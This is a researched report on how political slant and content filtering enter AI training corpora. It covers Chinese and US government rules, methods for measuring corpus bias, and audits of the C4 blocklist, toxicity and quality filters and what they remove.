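The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory. The main text contains the 5% limit on sources, the duty to filter and the 90% pass mark. The risk list, the keyword library, the question banks and the sampling tests are in appendices labelled "for reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the document, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

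A company that wants to launch a chatbot would still be taking a risk by ignoring the standard. The Interim Measures are binding, and the State Administration for Market Regulation presents the standard as support for the filing and registration of AI services.

The keyword libraries are not public, but Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) gives some idea of what such lists contain. It reports more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight search platforms available in China, including Microsoft's Bing. An investigator could turn these rules into test questions for a chatbot, although rules for search engines in 2023 may differ from those for chatbots now.

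Companies may also hold records of what they flagged in their training data, which would answer many of an investigator's questions. The draft of a companion standard, GB/T 45652, requires providers to label every item of training data with its source, check it for the 29 risks and record the result (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, 2024). Providers must "adequately" filter flagged material out of pretraining data, which leaves them some room, but they must remove all flagged material from AI-generated text used in post-training. The government issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text by that November.

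There is some evidence of enforcement, but little of it concerns political answers. Ablove and colleagues cite reports that the authorities ordered two sites to stop offering generative AI without meeting the legal requirements, and date the order to July 2023. In April 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, which also covered poor management of training data. The regulator said in June that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products. That total doesn't show how many, if any, were targeted for a chatbot's political answers. The case for a link between the rules and the refusals therefore rests more on the companies' incentives than on any known punishment.

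### A leaked dataset

In March 2025, reports described a dataset that seemed to show Chinese censorship of AI from the inside. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found hundreds of gigabytes of articles on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes a small part of the dataset. Each article came with the same instruction for a language model to act as a data annotator and sort the article into one of 38 categories. Military matters, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. Taiwan's political situation was the only specific example given in any category.

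The instruction's stated purpose is to filter information "for use in public opinion monitoring services", an industry that tracks what people write online, largely for government clients. This suggests a different use from the one Global Voices describes, which discusses the dataset as part of how Chinese chatbots learn to censor themselves. When China Media Project tried the prompt on Baidu's chatbot, the chatbot returned a category label. A developer could use such labels to remove articles from a training corpus, but nothing reported from the dataset shows that anyone did. China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu owned the data or determine whether a company or a regulator chose the categories.

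The dataset is therefore good evidence that someone in China uses language models to sort political news for monitoring, but weak evidence about why any chatbot refuses a question. Researchers could still use its categories to choose subjects to test.

### Neutrality rules for US federal purchases

The main American rule on political slant is an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be accurate on factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI)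 as its example of an ideological dogma, and defines DEI to include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The order gives an investigator much less to test than the Chinese standard does. It suggests that answers about race and sex might change, but it contains no test questions or pass marks. It also allows vendors to satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing ideological judgments, for example in a system prompt or specification. Investigators therefore have at least as much reason to expect more paperwork as to expect different answers. If models began to discuss race differently after July 2025, the order might be the reason, but OpenAI and Anthropic were also working on political bias that year. A vendor could also write a separate system prompt for government customers and leave the public chatbot unchanged.

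The paperwork may be the more useful result. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to request at least four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Many developers already publish the first two. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict, and the methods and results of bias tests. They may ask about any training done outside the United States and any changes made to comply with another government's rules.

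An honest answer to that last question would be direct evidence for the fourth claim. For instance, a vendor whose product runs on a Chinese model might have to disclose that the model's developer adapted it to Chinese content rules. But the answer would go to the agency, and the guidance doesn't require anyone to publish it. Agencies also don't have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, though they should check those models themselves.

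Some agencies ask for more than the minimum. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) tells contracting officers to request a plan for bias testing and a description of where the data came from. It also provides for independent tests with paired prompts, similar to Anthropic's. Vendors have reason to cooperate because they could lose a contract, and Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advises them to review the new clauses carefully to reduce that risk.

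The administration's case for the order starts with past failures. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them, and another declined to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups. The government argues that it shouldn't buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda, and that it can set this condition as a customer without regulating the private market. The pope example is strong because those pictures were inaccurate whatever one thinks of DEI.

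The main objection is that the order itself isn't neutral. It names ideas associated with one political side as dogma and names none from the other, so a developer could satisfy it by biasing a model the opposite way. Vought's guidance partly meets this objection by restating the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". The order's two principles can also conflict. Whether there is systemic racism in mortgage lending, for example, is partly a question of fact, and a model trained to avoid the concept might answer it less truthfully. Neutrality is also hard to measure. When the Pentagon ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, a critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* called the deadline unrealistic for "such a fundamentally difficult challenge".

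The order and the guidance are both still in force, although the guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies now differ in how they apply them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that included the "unbiased AI principles". In August, Will (2026) reported that these principles were among the main points of dispute in comments on the draft from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

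The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA removed most mentions of the principles, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend its use at any time. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that a formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

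By contrast, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy called compliance with the White House directives mandatory in a memo dated 20 October, a day after the GSA clause took effect. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the memo came with templates for writing the principles into contracts and for telling vendors what documents to supply. A company selling the same model to both agencies could therefore find the neutrality principle in its Pentagon contract and very little of it in its GSA contract.

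## Measuring the slant of a corpus that can be read

Laws and company documents can suggest what a developer put into a corpus or kept out of it, and when the corpus is open, an investigator can check. But open corpora are too large to read in full. The training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents. The usual method is to define the slant, draw a random sample, classify the documents with a program, check the program against text that people have labelled, estimate the share of documents in each class with a margin of error, and compare the shares with a baseline. A poor choice at any of these steps can change the result.

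### Defining the slant

Most studies place text on a scale from left to right. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) points out that this scale combines separate issues, such as economic policy and human rights, and that a text can lean left on one issue and right on another. A classifier will also assign a meaningless label to nonpolitical text, such as a cake recipe, so it needs a way to identify political text.

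In the broadest study of this kind so far, Ceron and colleagues classified text as left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covers text without political content and political text with no evident lean. Their instructions to the classifier define left and right in American terms. The instructions treat "death tax" as a sign of the right and "estate tax" as a sign of the left, and the classifier looks for a bias towards Democratic or Republican viewpoints. A British article defending the National Health Service might well count as left-leaning under these instructions, though many British Conservatives would agree with it.

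### Drawing the sample and checking the classifier

A corpus is often stored source by source, so a sample of its first million documents could come entirely from one archive. Ceron and colleagues avoided this with reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection even when the total is unknown. To sample 500,000 documents, the program keeps the first 500,000 it reads. Each later document then replaces a random document in the sample with a probability of 500,000 divided by the number read so far, which is one in two for the millionth document.

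The percentages describe only English prose, because the analysis excluded code, mathematics and documents in other languages. A corpus could be full of hostile Chinese-language articles about Liu Xiaobo without changing the percentages. Each document also counts once, whatever its length, although a model trains on far more words from a book than from a blog comment.

Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, then classified each document. If one labeled it with a side and the other labeled it neutral, the document counted for that side. This rule catches more political documents but also mislabels more neutral ones. If the models gave opposite sides, Gemma's label stood.

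Precision and recall measure how well such a classifier works. For left-leaning documents, precision is the share of documents labelled left-leaning that really are, and recall is the share of all left-leaning documents that the classifier finds. On 2,923 hand-labelled articles from popular American news sites, the classifier had a precision of 83% for the left and 80% for the right, and a recall of 59% for the left and 75% for the right. It therefore missed a larger share of the left-leaning articles than of the right-leaning ones, mostly by calling them neutral.

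The test labels can be wrong too. Two people labelled 200 documents from Dolma, an open corpus, for their stance on eight policy issues. Ceron and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. For example, if two annotators agree on 90% of documents but would have agreed on 80% by chance because most documents are neutral, kappa is 0.5, since they achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. The average kappa in the study was 0.655, with 0.887 for environmental protection and 0.483 for restrictive financial policy. If trained people often disagree about whether a text favours budget cuts, a classifier's score on that issue can't be very informative.

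A classifier can also score well on a test by recognising an article's source instead of judging its content. Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, found that existing models tend to recognise which outlet published an article, even when they were trained only to predict its bias. Such a model could do well on familiar newspapers but badly on an unfamiliar blog. General-purpose language models may avoid this problem, but they can be slanted themselves. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 leaned slightly to the left of human raters when it classified news sources. Investigators should therefore check a classifier's errors on left-leaning and right-leaning material separately, because an overall accuracy figure can hide a difference between the two.

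### Searching for a rare subject

Random samples, like the spot checks in China's standard, often miss rare subjects. Even a sample of 500,000 documents will probably miss a subject that appears in only one document per million. An investigator who wants to know what a corpus contains about Liu Xiaobo should therefore search all of it.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools to count and search the contents of ten corpora, including C4, The Pile and RedPajama. The counts show, for example, which websites supply the most text and how many documents are duplicates. About half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates, so a search that returns 1,000 pages about a dissident may have found one article many times rather than 1,000 separate opinions. The copies still matter if the developer trained on them.

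*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a faster tool for finding exact phrases. It sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so all occurrences of "Liu Xiaobo" sit next to each other and the program only has to find where they begin and end. It can count a phrase in RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds. Anyone can use it through a website or a free programming interface, which had answered more than 700 million queries by July 2025, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025). Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists the corpora it covers, including the complete training data of several OLMo models.

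An exact search for his name misses misspellings and descriptions such as "the jailed Nobel laureate". *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that tolerates such variation when searching corpora of similar size. Even so, an investigator should search for several names and descriptions, in every relevant language, before concluding that a corpus has nothing on a subject.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's answer instead. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as the cause of the answer. The documents may also be irrelevant. When Willison asked OLMo 3 about himself, it wrongly said that he worked at Anthropic, and the documents OLMoTrace displayed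 had nothing to do with him.

| Tool | What it can answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| What's In My Big Data | How many documents mention a term, and which sites supply most text | Covers ten older corpora |
| infini-gram | How often an exact phrase occurs, and where | Misses synonyms and paraphrases |
| SoftMatcha 2 | Where close variants of a phrase occur | Similar wording can have a different meaning |
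| OLMoTrace | Which parts of an answer occur word for word in the training data | A match isn't a cause |

All four can support the claim that material is in the corpus, but a person or program must still classify the search results to determine which side the material favours.

### Six datasets and their leanings

Ceron and colleagues applied their classifier to the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose models whose training datasets don't overlap, so that similar results couldn't come from shared files. For OLMo 3, they also had two post-training datasets, one of example answers and one of preferred and rejected answers.

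| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
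| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, but on average only 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned either way.

The post-training data contain less political content, but that content is more one-sided, possibly because some of it teaches the model to avoid causing harm. When the researchers grouped the political documents by topic, several groups in the post-training data had keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respectful". An example answer that declines to write an ethnic joke could easily count as left-leaning under their definition, though its author may have had no political aim.

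The intervals in the table come from bootstrapping. The researchers drew 10,000 new samples from their sample, with repeats allowed, and recorded how much the ratio varied. The intervals show how much the ratio might have differed if they had drawn other documents. They don't account for documents that the classifier misclassified, which can matter much more.

### Correcting the ratio by hand

Ceron and colleagues also tested the classifier on 145 political documents from Dolma, which resemble the corpus more closely than news articles do. Precision was 97% and recall 81% for left-leaning documents, compared with 85% and 89% for right-leaning ones. An investigator can correct the shares measured for Dolma 3 by multiplying each by precision, which removes false positives, and dividing by recall, which adds the documents the classifier missed.

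- Left: 3.84% × 0.97 ÷ 0.81 = 4.60%
- Right: 2.17% × 0.85 ÷ 0.89 = 2.07%
- Corrected ratio: 4.60 ÷ 2.07 = 2.2

The correction raises the ratio from 1.77 to about 2.2, far outside the published interval of 1.73 to 1.82. The corrected figure may also be wrong, because the 145 test documents all leaned left or right, so the test couldn't measure how often the classifier mistakes a neutral document for a political one. The classifier labeled about 94% of the documents in Dolma 3 neutral, and with so many neutral documents, even a low error rate would mislabel many of them as political.

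The news test included neutral articles, and the classifier wrongly gave 14% of them a political lean. Its error rate on the ordinary web text in Dolma 3 must be much lower. At 14%, it would have wrongly flagged roughly 13% of the corpus, but it flagged only 6% in total, including the documents that really were political. The rate is presumably lower because a recipe is easier to recognise as neutral than a report about Congress. Ceron and colleagues examined 30,000 of the neutral documents across their datasets and found that they mostly covered subjects such as casual conversation, programming and arithmetic.

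Nobody knows how much lower the rate is, and small differences can substantially change the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3, or about 0.94% of the corpus. If it labels them all left-leaning, the documents it correctly flagged as left-leaning fall to 2.90% of the corpus and the ratio falls to 1.3. If it labels them all right-leaning, the documents it correctly flagged as right-leaning fall to 1.23% and the ratio rises to 3.1.

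Error rates vary between corpora even for much simpler tasks. Elazar and colleagues used the same rules to find phone numbers in their ten corpora, then checked 100 matches from each by hand. All of the matches from a collection of scientific papers were real phone numbers, compared with 7% of those from a collection of image captions.

A better correction would use documents drawn at random from Dolma 3, including many that the classifier labeled neutral. If annotators read 1,000 of the neutral documents and found ten that leaned left, the left's share would rise by about 0.94 percentage points, a quarter of the original figure. Ten documents are too few for a precise estimate, so the annotators would probably need to read several thousand.

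Ceron and colleagues separately checked where the documents came from. Left-leaning news sites supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3, and right-leaning ones supplied 0.20%. This supports the direction of the result, but their list contained 74 left-leaning sites and only 20 right-leaning ones. Per site, left-leaning outlets supplied only about one and a half times as much text. Labels for whole outlets are also crude, since a newspaper's opinion and sports pages get the same rating. Haider and colleagues (2026) criticise commercial ratings of this kind for giving each publisher one fixed score. The evidence that Dolma 3 contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text is therefore fairly good, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

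### Comparing the corpus with the model

A model doesn't necessarily share the skew of its training corpus. To compare the two, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues. A corpus's score is the number of documents that support a policy minus the number that oppose it, divided by their total. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives (839 − 217) ÷ 1,056, or 0.59. For free-market economic policy, 397 were in favor and 1,153 against, which gives −0.49.

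To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week, from European websites that help voters choose a party. They gave each model 72 versions of each statement, repeating each version 30 times, to make sure that a stance didn't depend on the wording. The correlation of 0.88 is an average over seven comparisons, each between a model's eight scores and those of its training data.

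That figure is less impressive than it looks, because each correlation rests on only eight points and the intervals are therefore wide. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, had a correlation of 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so its data are compatible with no relationship. Also, five of the seven comparisons behind the average involve versions of OLMo 3, which are hardly independent of each other.

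A larger problem is that the pretraining corpora all lean the same way on every issue. Their scores correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and The Pile at 0.997. Falcon 2 correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, so its correlation with The Pile, a different model's training corpus, must lie between about 0.84 and 0.91. The method therefore can't identify which of the two corpora Falcon 2 learned from. Falcon 2's scores could match RefinedWeb's because the model learned its stances from that corpus, or because almost any large collection of English web text favours environmental protection and opposes strict migration policy.

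The post-training results have a similar weakness. OLMo 3's correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 before post-training and 0.96 after training on example answers. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already established the match between data and model. This is plausible because the stances pointed the same way throughout, but the intervals overlap heavily and only one model family had the necessary data. Models also follow instructions poorly before post-training, which makes their stances harder to measure.

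*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 political topics in C4. The team had a language model rate documents from several political perspectives, so the result wouldn't depend on one point of view. C4 leaned clearly to the left on social subjects such as abortion and gender equality, which fits Ceron and colleagues' study of RefinedWeb. On economic topics C4 was fairly balanced, whereas Ceron and colleagues found about three opponents of free-market policy for every supporter in RefinedWeb. Both corpora consist of web text, so the difference may well come from how each team defined its topics and chose its documents. The finding on social issues is more secure than the one on economic issues because both studies reached it using different methods.

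The C4 study also compared the corpus with two small models. A summary by the company OwnYourAI, *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, gives correlations of 0.56 and 0.40. The lower one could easily be due to chance. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that 0.88 may be unusually high.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more data points, drawn from 32 US Supreme Court cases on which pollsters had surveyed at least 1,500 Americans. For each case, they searched five corpora for keywords and had a language model rate how strongly each matching document supported the court's decision. For a case about lethal injection, the search found 206 documents in Dolma. They then asked eight models about the same cases.

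Two versions of OLMo, both trained on Dolma, correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63. Those correlations are lower than 0.88, but they are based on four times as many data points and are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma also correlated significantly with Dolma, and nobody outside those companies knows what data they were trained on. The eight policy issues raise the same problem, which appears here with real models.

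Xu and colleagues also show why investigators shouldn't just pick the highest correlation. Llama 3 70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an open approximation of its training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats' opinions. The difference was not significant under a Williams test, which compares two correlations that share a variable. The answers therefore don't show whether the model resembles its training data more than it resembles Democrats' opinions.

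### What counts as unbiased

A ratio of 1.77 is evidence of bias only if someone expected a different ratio. The simplest expectation is equal shares, which doesn't require a survey but assumes that there are two sides and that both deserve the same space. Ceron and colleagues reject equal shares as a goal because giving every opinion an equal chance could include defences of Nazism.

A corpus could instead match what people believe. The Supreme Court survey makes this possible for American politics. In a case about limits on religious gatherings during the pandemic, 53.6% of respondents agreed with the court, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. A corpus in which half the documents agreed would be close to the public overall and far from either party. But someone still has to choose which population the corpus should match. Americans are an odd standard for a model used in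 India or Nigeria, and a survey of mainland China would be a poor guide to what a model should say about Liu Xiaobo, because censorship limits what people there can learn about him.

Accuracy is the best standard for factual questions. Giving equal space to the false claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist would make a corpus worse, even if it made it more balanced. But accuracy can't be the standard for questions of value, such as how much a government should spend on welfare, and many political documents mix facts with values. Developers may also apply a standard to the model's answers and leave the corpus as it is. For example, Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and a model trained on skewed text might still meet that standard.

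The choice of standard matters outside politics too. An investigator studying gender could use infini-gram to compare how often a corpus contains "the nurse said she" and "the nurse said he". If nine in ten matches used "she", the corpus would look biased compared with equal shares, but not compared with the actual workforce, since most nurses are women. For religion, an investigator could start with an analysis in *What's In My Big Data?* that counts how often words for demographic groups appear alongside positive or negative language. Such counts can mislead, because a news report about an attack on a mosque puts "Muslims" next to very negative words without being hostile to Muslims.

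Correcting one slant can also create another. Going by the classifier's labels, a developer would have to delete about 44% of the left-leaning documents in Dolma 3 to get equal shares of left- and right-leaning documents. Ceron and colleagues found that the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities, gender equality and affordable housing were more typical of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones, so the balanced corpus would probably contain much less text about minorities.

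## Finding out what the filters removed

Measurements of a finished corpus, such as the left and right shares for Dolma 3, describe only the text that survived filtering. For web text, that can be a small part of what the developer started with. Dodge and colleagues released a version of C4 filtered only for English, which has about 1.4 trillion tokens. The finished corpus has 156 billion, so the other filters removed nearly nine-tenths of the text. Many of the rules target fragments and placeholder text, which is little loss. But when a subject is scarce in the finished corpus, a search can't show whether people rarely wrote about it or a filter removed what they wrote.

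### Comparing what goes in with what comes out

To find out what a filter removed, an investigator needs the filter itself (its code, word list or classifier) and text that hasn't been through it. Common Crawl is free to download and works for most web filters. The investigator labels each page by topic, dialect, region or the group it mentions, runs the filter, and calculates the percentage of pages removed for each label. It also helps to read a sample of the removed pages, since a high removal rate may be justified.

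To see why the labels matter, suppose a filter meant to keep out pornography removes every page that contains the word "sex".

| Subject | Pages before | Pages removed | Removal rate | Share of corpus before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Health | 9,000 | 1,350 | 15% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 3,400 | 3.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
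| All pages | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The rule doesn't mention gay people, yet it removes pages about same-sex marriage at five times the average rate. Someone with only the finished corpus would see that the subject makes up 0.8% of it and have no reason to suspect a filter. A blocklist that contained "subversion" but no names would also remove text about Liu Xiaobo, because reports of his trial use the word.

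### The main types of filter

The simplest type of filter is a word blocklist. C4's filter removes any page that contains a word on a public list of obscene terms. The list was originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

To filter web pages for "quality", a developer trains a classifier to distinguish a small set of text it considers high-quality from ordinary web pages, scores every page and keeps only the top scorers, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues describe in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. For GPT-3, OpenAI's preferred text included Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. A high score means that a page resembles the preferred text, and the resemblance can be superficial. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles,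 which reversed the decision of the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, for about 7% of the documents.

Toxicity classifiers, such as Google's widely known Perspective API, score text for abuse, threats or obscenity. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues tested Perspective on 491 expert-labelled web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025). About 80% of the pages it flagged were harmful, but it found only 51% of the harmful pages. The team also separated pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it, such as advice on preventing suicide. Harmful pages made up 2.1% to 4.1% of the web corpora they examined, and pages discussing harm made up 3.4% to 10.6%. A filter that removes pages based on their subject alone could therefore remove more discussion of harm than harmful text.

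Some developers block whole websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes filtering with a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in a page's address. It reports that commonly used blocklists wrongly include popular blogging platforms. For the multilingual corpus OSCAR, *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) bases adult-content filtering on a list that schools use to control internet access. The list's adult section has about 3.7 million entries, including social networks where users might post such material. Filtering by site could therefore remove a dissident's posts because other people use the same site for pornography.

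Language detectors remove pages that don't seem to be in the right language. C4 includes only pages that its detector rates as at least 99% likely to be English. These programs can misclassify unfamiliar names or reject a page that also contains a translation.

### The C4 blocklist

In the best-known audit of a filter, published in 2021, Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had been through every filter except the blocklist. The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but those pages contained 21% of the text. The average removed page was about 1,400 tokens long, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. This is probably because one listed word is enough to remove a page, and a long page is more likely to contain one.

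The researchers then sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among pages that mentioned the identity terms they tested, those with terms for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of removed pages, they judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

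The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that a program that guesses a text's dialect labeled as African American English and 32% of those it labeled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it labeled as White-aligned English.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with the same program in *Data Caricatures*. Their count of African American English pages fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. But they also had three native speakers read 1,054 of the texts, and the readers often disagreed with the program. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that the program had given a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those it had given more than 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% figure therefore partly measures how the blocklist treats pages about rap.

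It is more certain that the blocklist made African American English rarer than by how much, because a second program, which looks for grammatical features such as "he be driving", found that the blocklist made every feature rarer. The blocklist only partly explains why the dialect is scarce, since the first program labeled just 0.11% of pages as African American English before the blocklist was applied and 0.07% after.

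These numbers are good evidence about what the blocklist removed, but they don't show that anyone wanted to remove a dialect. The list's origin in autocomplete suggests that nobody considered the question. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text. A public word list does have one advantage over a private classifier, because outsiders can run it and find its mistakes.

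### Which people the filters remove

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) is the broadest comparison of filters meant to reduce harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on the same five samples from the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. They identified the named people in each sample and looked up their gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata, which gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. The origin category "post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

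| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
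| Quality classifier (Reddit links) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically remove more mentions of women. The pattern is clear for C4's list, Dolma's classifier and profanity-check, which The Pile's makers used. For Perspective, the gap between Western women and Western men is about four mentions per sample, too small to mean much.

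C4's word list also changes the corpus as a whole less than the removal rates suggest. Western women account for 17.3% of mentions before filtering and, by the table's figures, 17.0% after it. The Reddit-based quality classifier removes so much more text about men that Western women's share rises to 20.0%. An investigator who looked only at the filters designed to reduce harm would therefore miss this larger, opposite change.

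Quality classifiers were also poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that the other filters flagged as harmful. The toxicity classifiers often disagreed with each other. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

Part of the gender gap comes from particular occupations. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that isn't one of the group's most common occupations in the sample. Some readers will think filters should do this. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, where men and Westerners are overrepresented, so it provides little evidence about how filters treat text about ordinary people.

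### Audits by topic, region and identity

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves on "about" pages to label 10.3 million websites by topic, occupation and country. They then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. This design is strong because the labels don't come from the text that the filters judge.

One test removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a filter that ignored occupation would have removed about 10% of each occupation's pages. The classifier modelled on GPT-3's removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. When the test kept only the top 10%, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. These classifiers seem to select for topic at least as much as for good writing.

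Several language detectors gave low scores to English pages from Asia. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from East Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained a second language, while others had names of products, people or places that the detector didn't recognise as English. Pages from Asia still scored lowest after the researchers allowed for topic. The filters favoured individuals over organisations, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores.

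Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of texts in African American English and mainstream American English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American English texts lower scores. But the texts' dialect labels came from the program that the team's own readers had found unreliable, so this result needs the same caution as the C4 figures.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent audit of four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check text while a chatbot is in use. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages are not removal rates, because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged. They show which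 filter did the flagging, but not how often text about transgender people gets flagged overall. The same limitation applies to the audit's most extreme result, a rate of 99.3% for mentions of Central Americans.

Two students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This suggests the filters make many mistakes, but the sample deliberately included extra cases where the systems disagreed, so the error rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

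Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a category for politically sensitive topics. Among sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" verdicts were in this category. Alibaba built Qwen3Guard to check conversations, but a developer could also run it on a training corpus.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers openly remove subjects they consider dangerous, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. This is a content restriction, but the developer gives a public reason for it.

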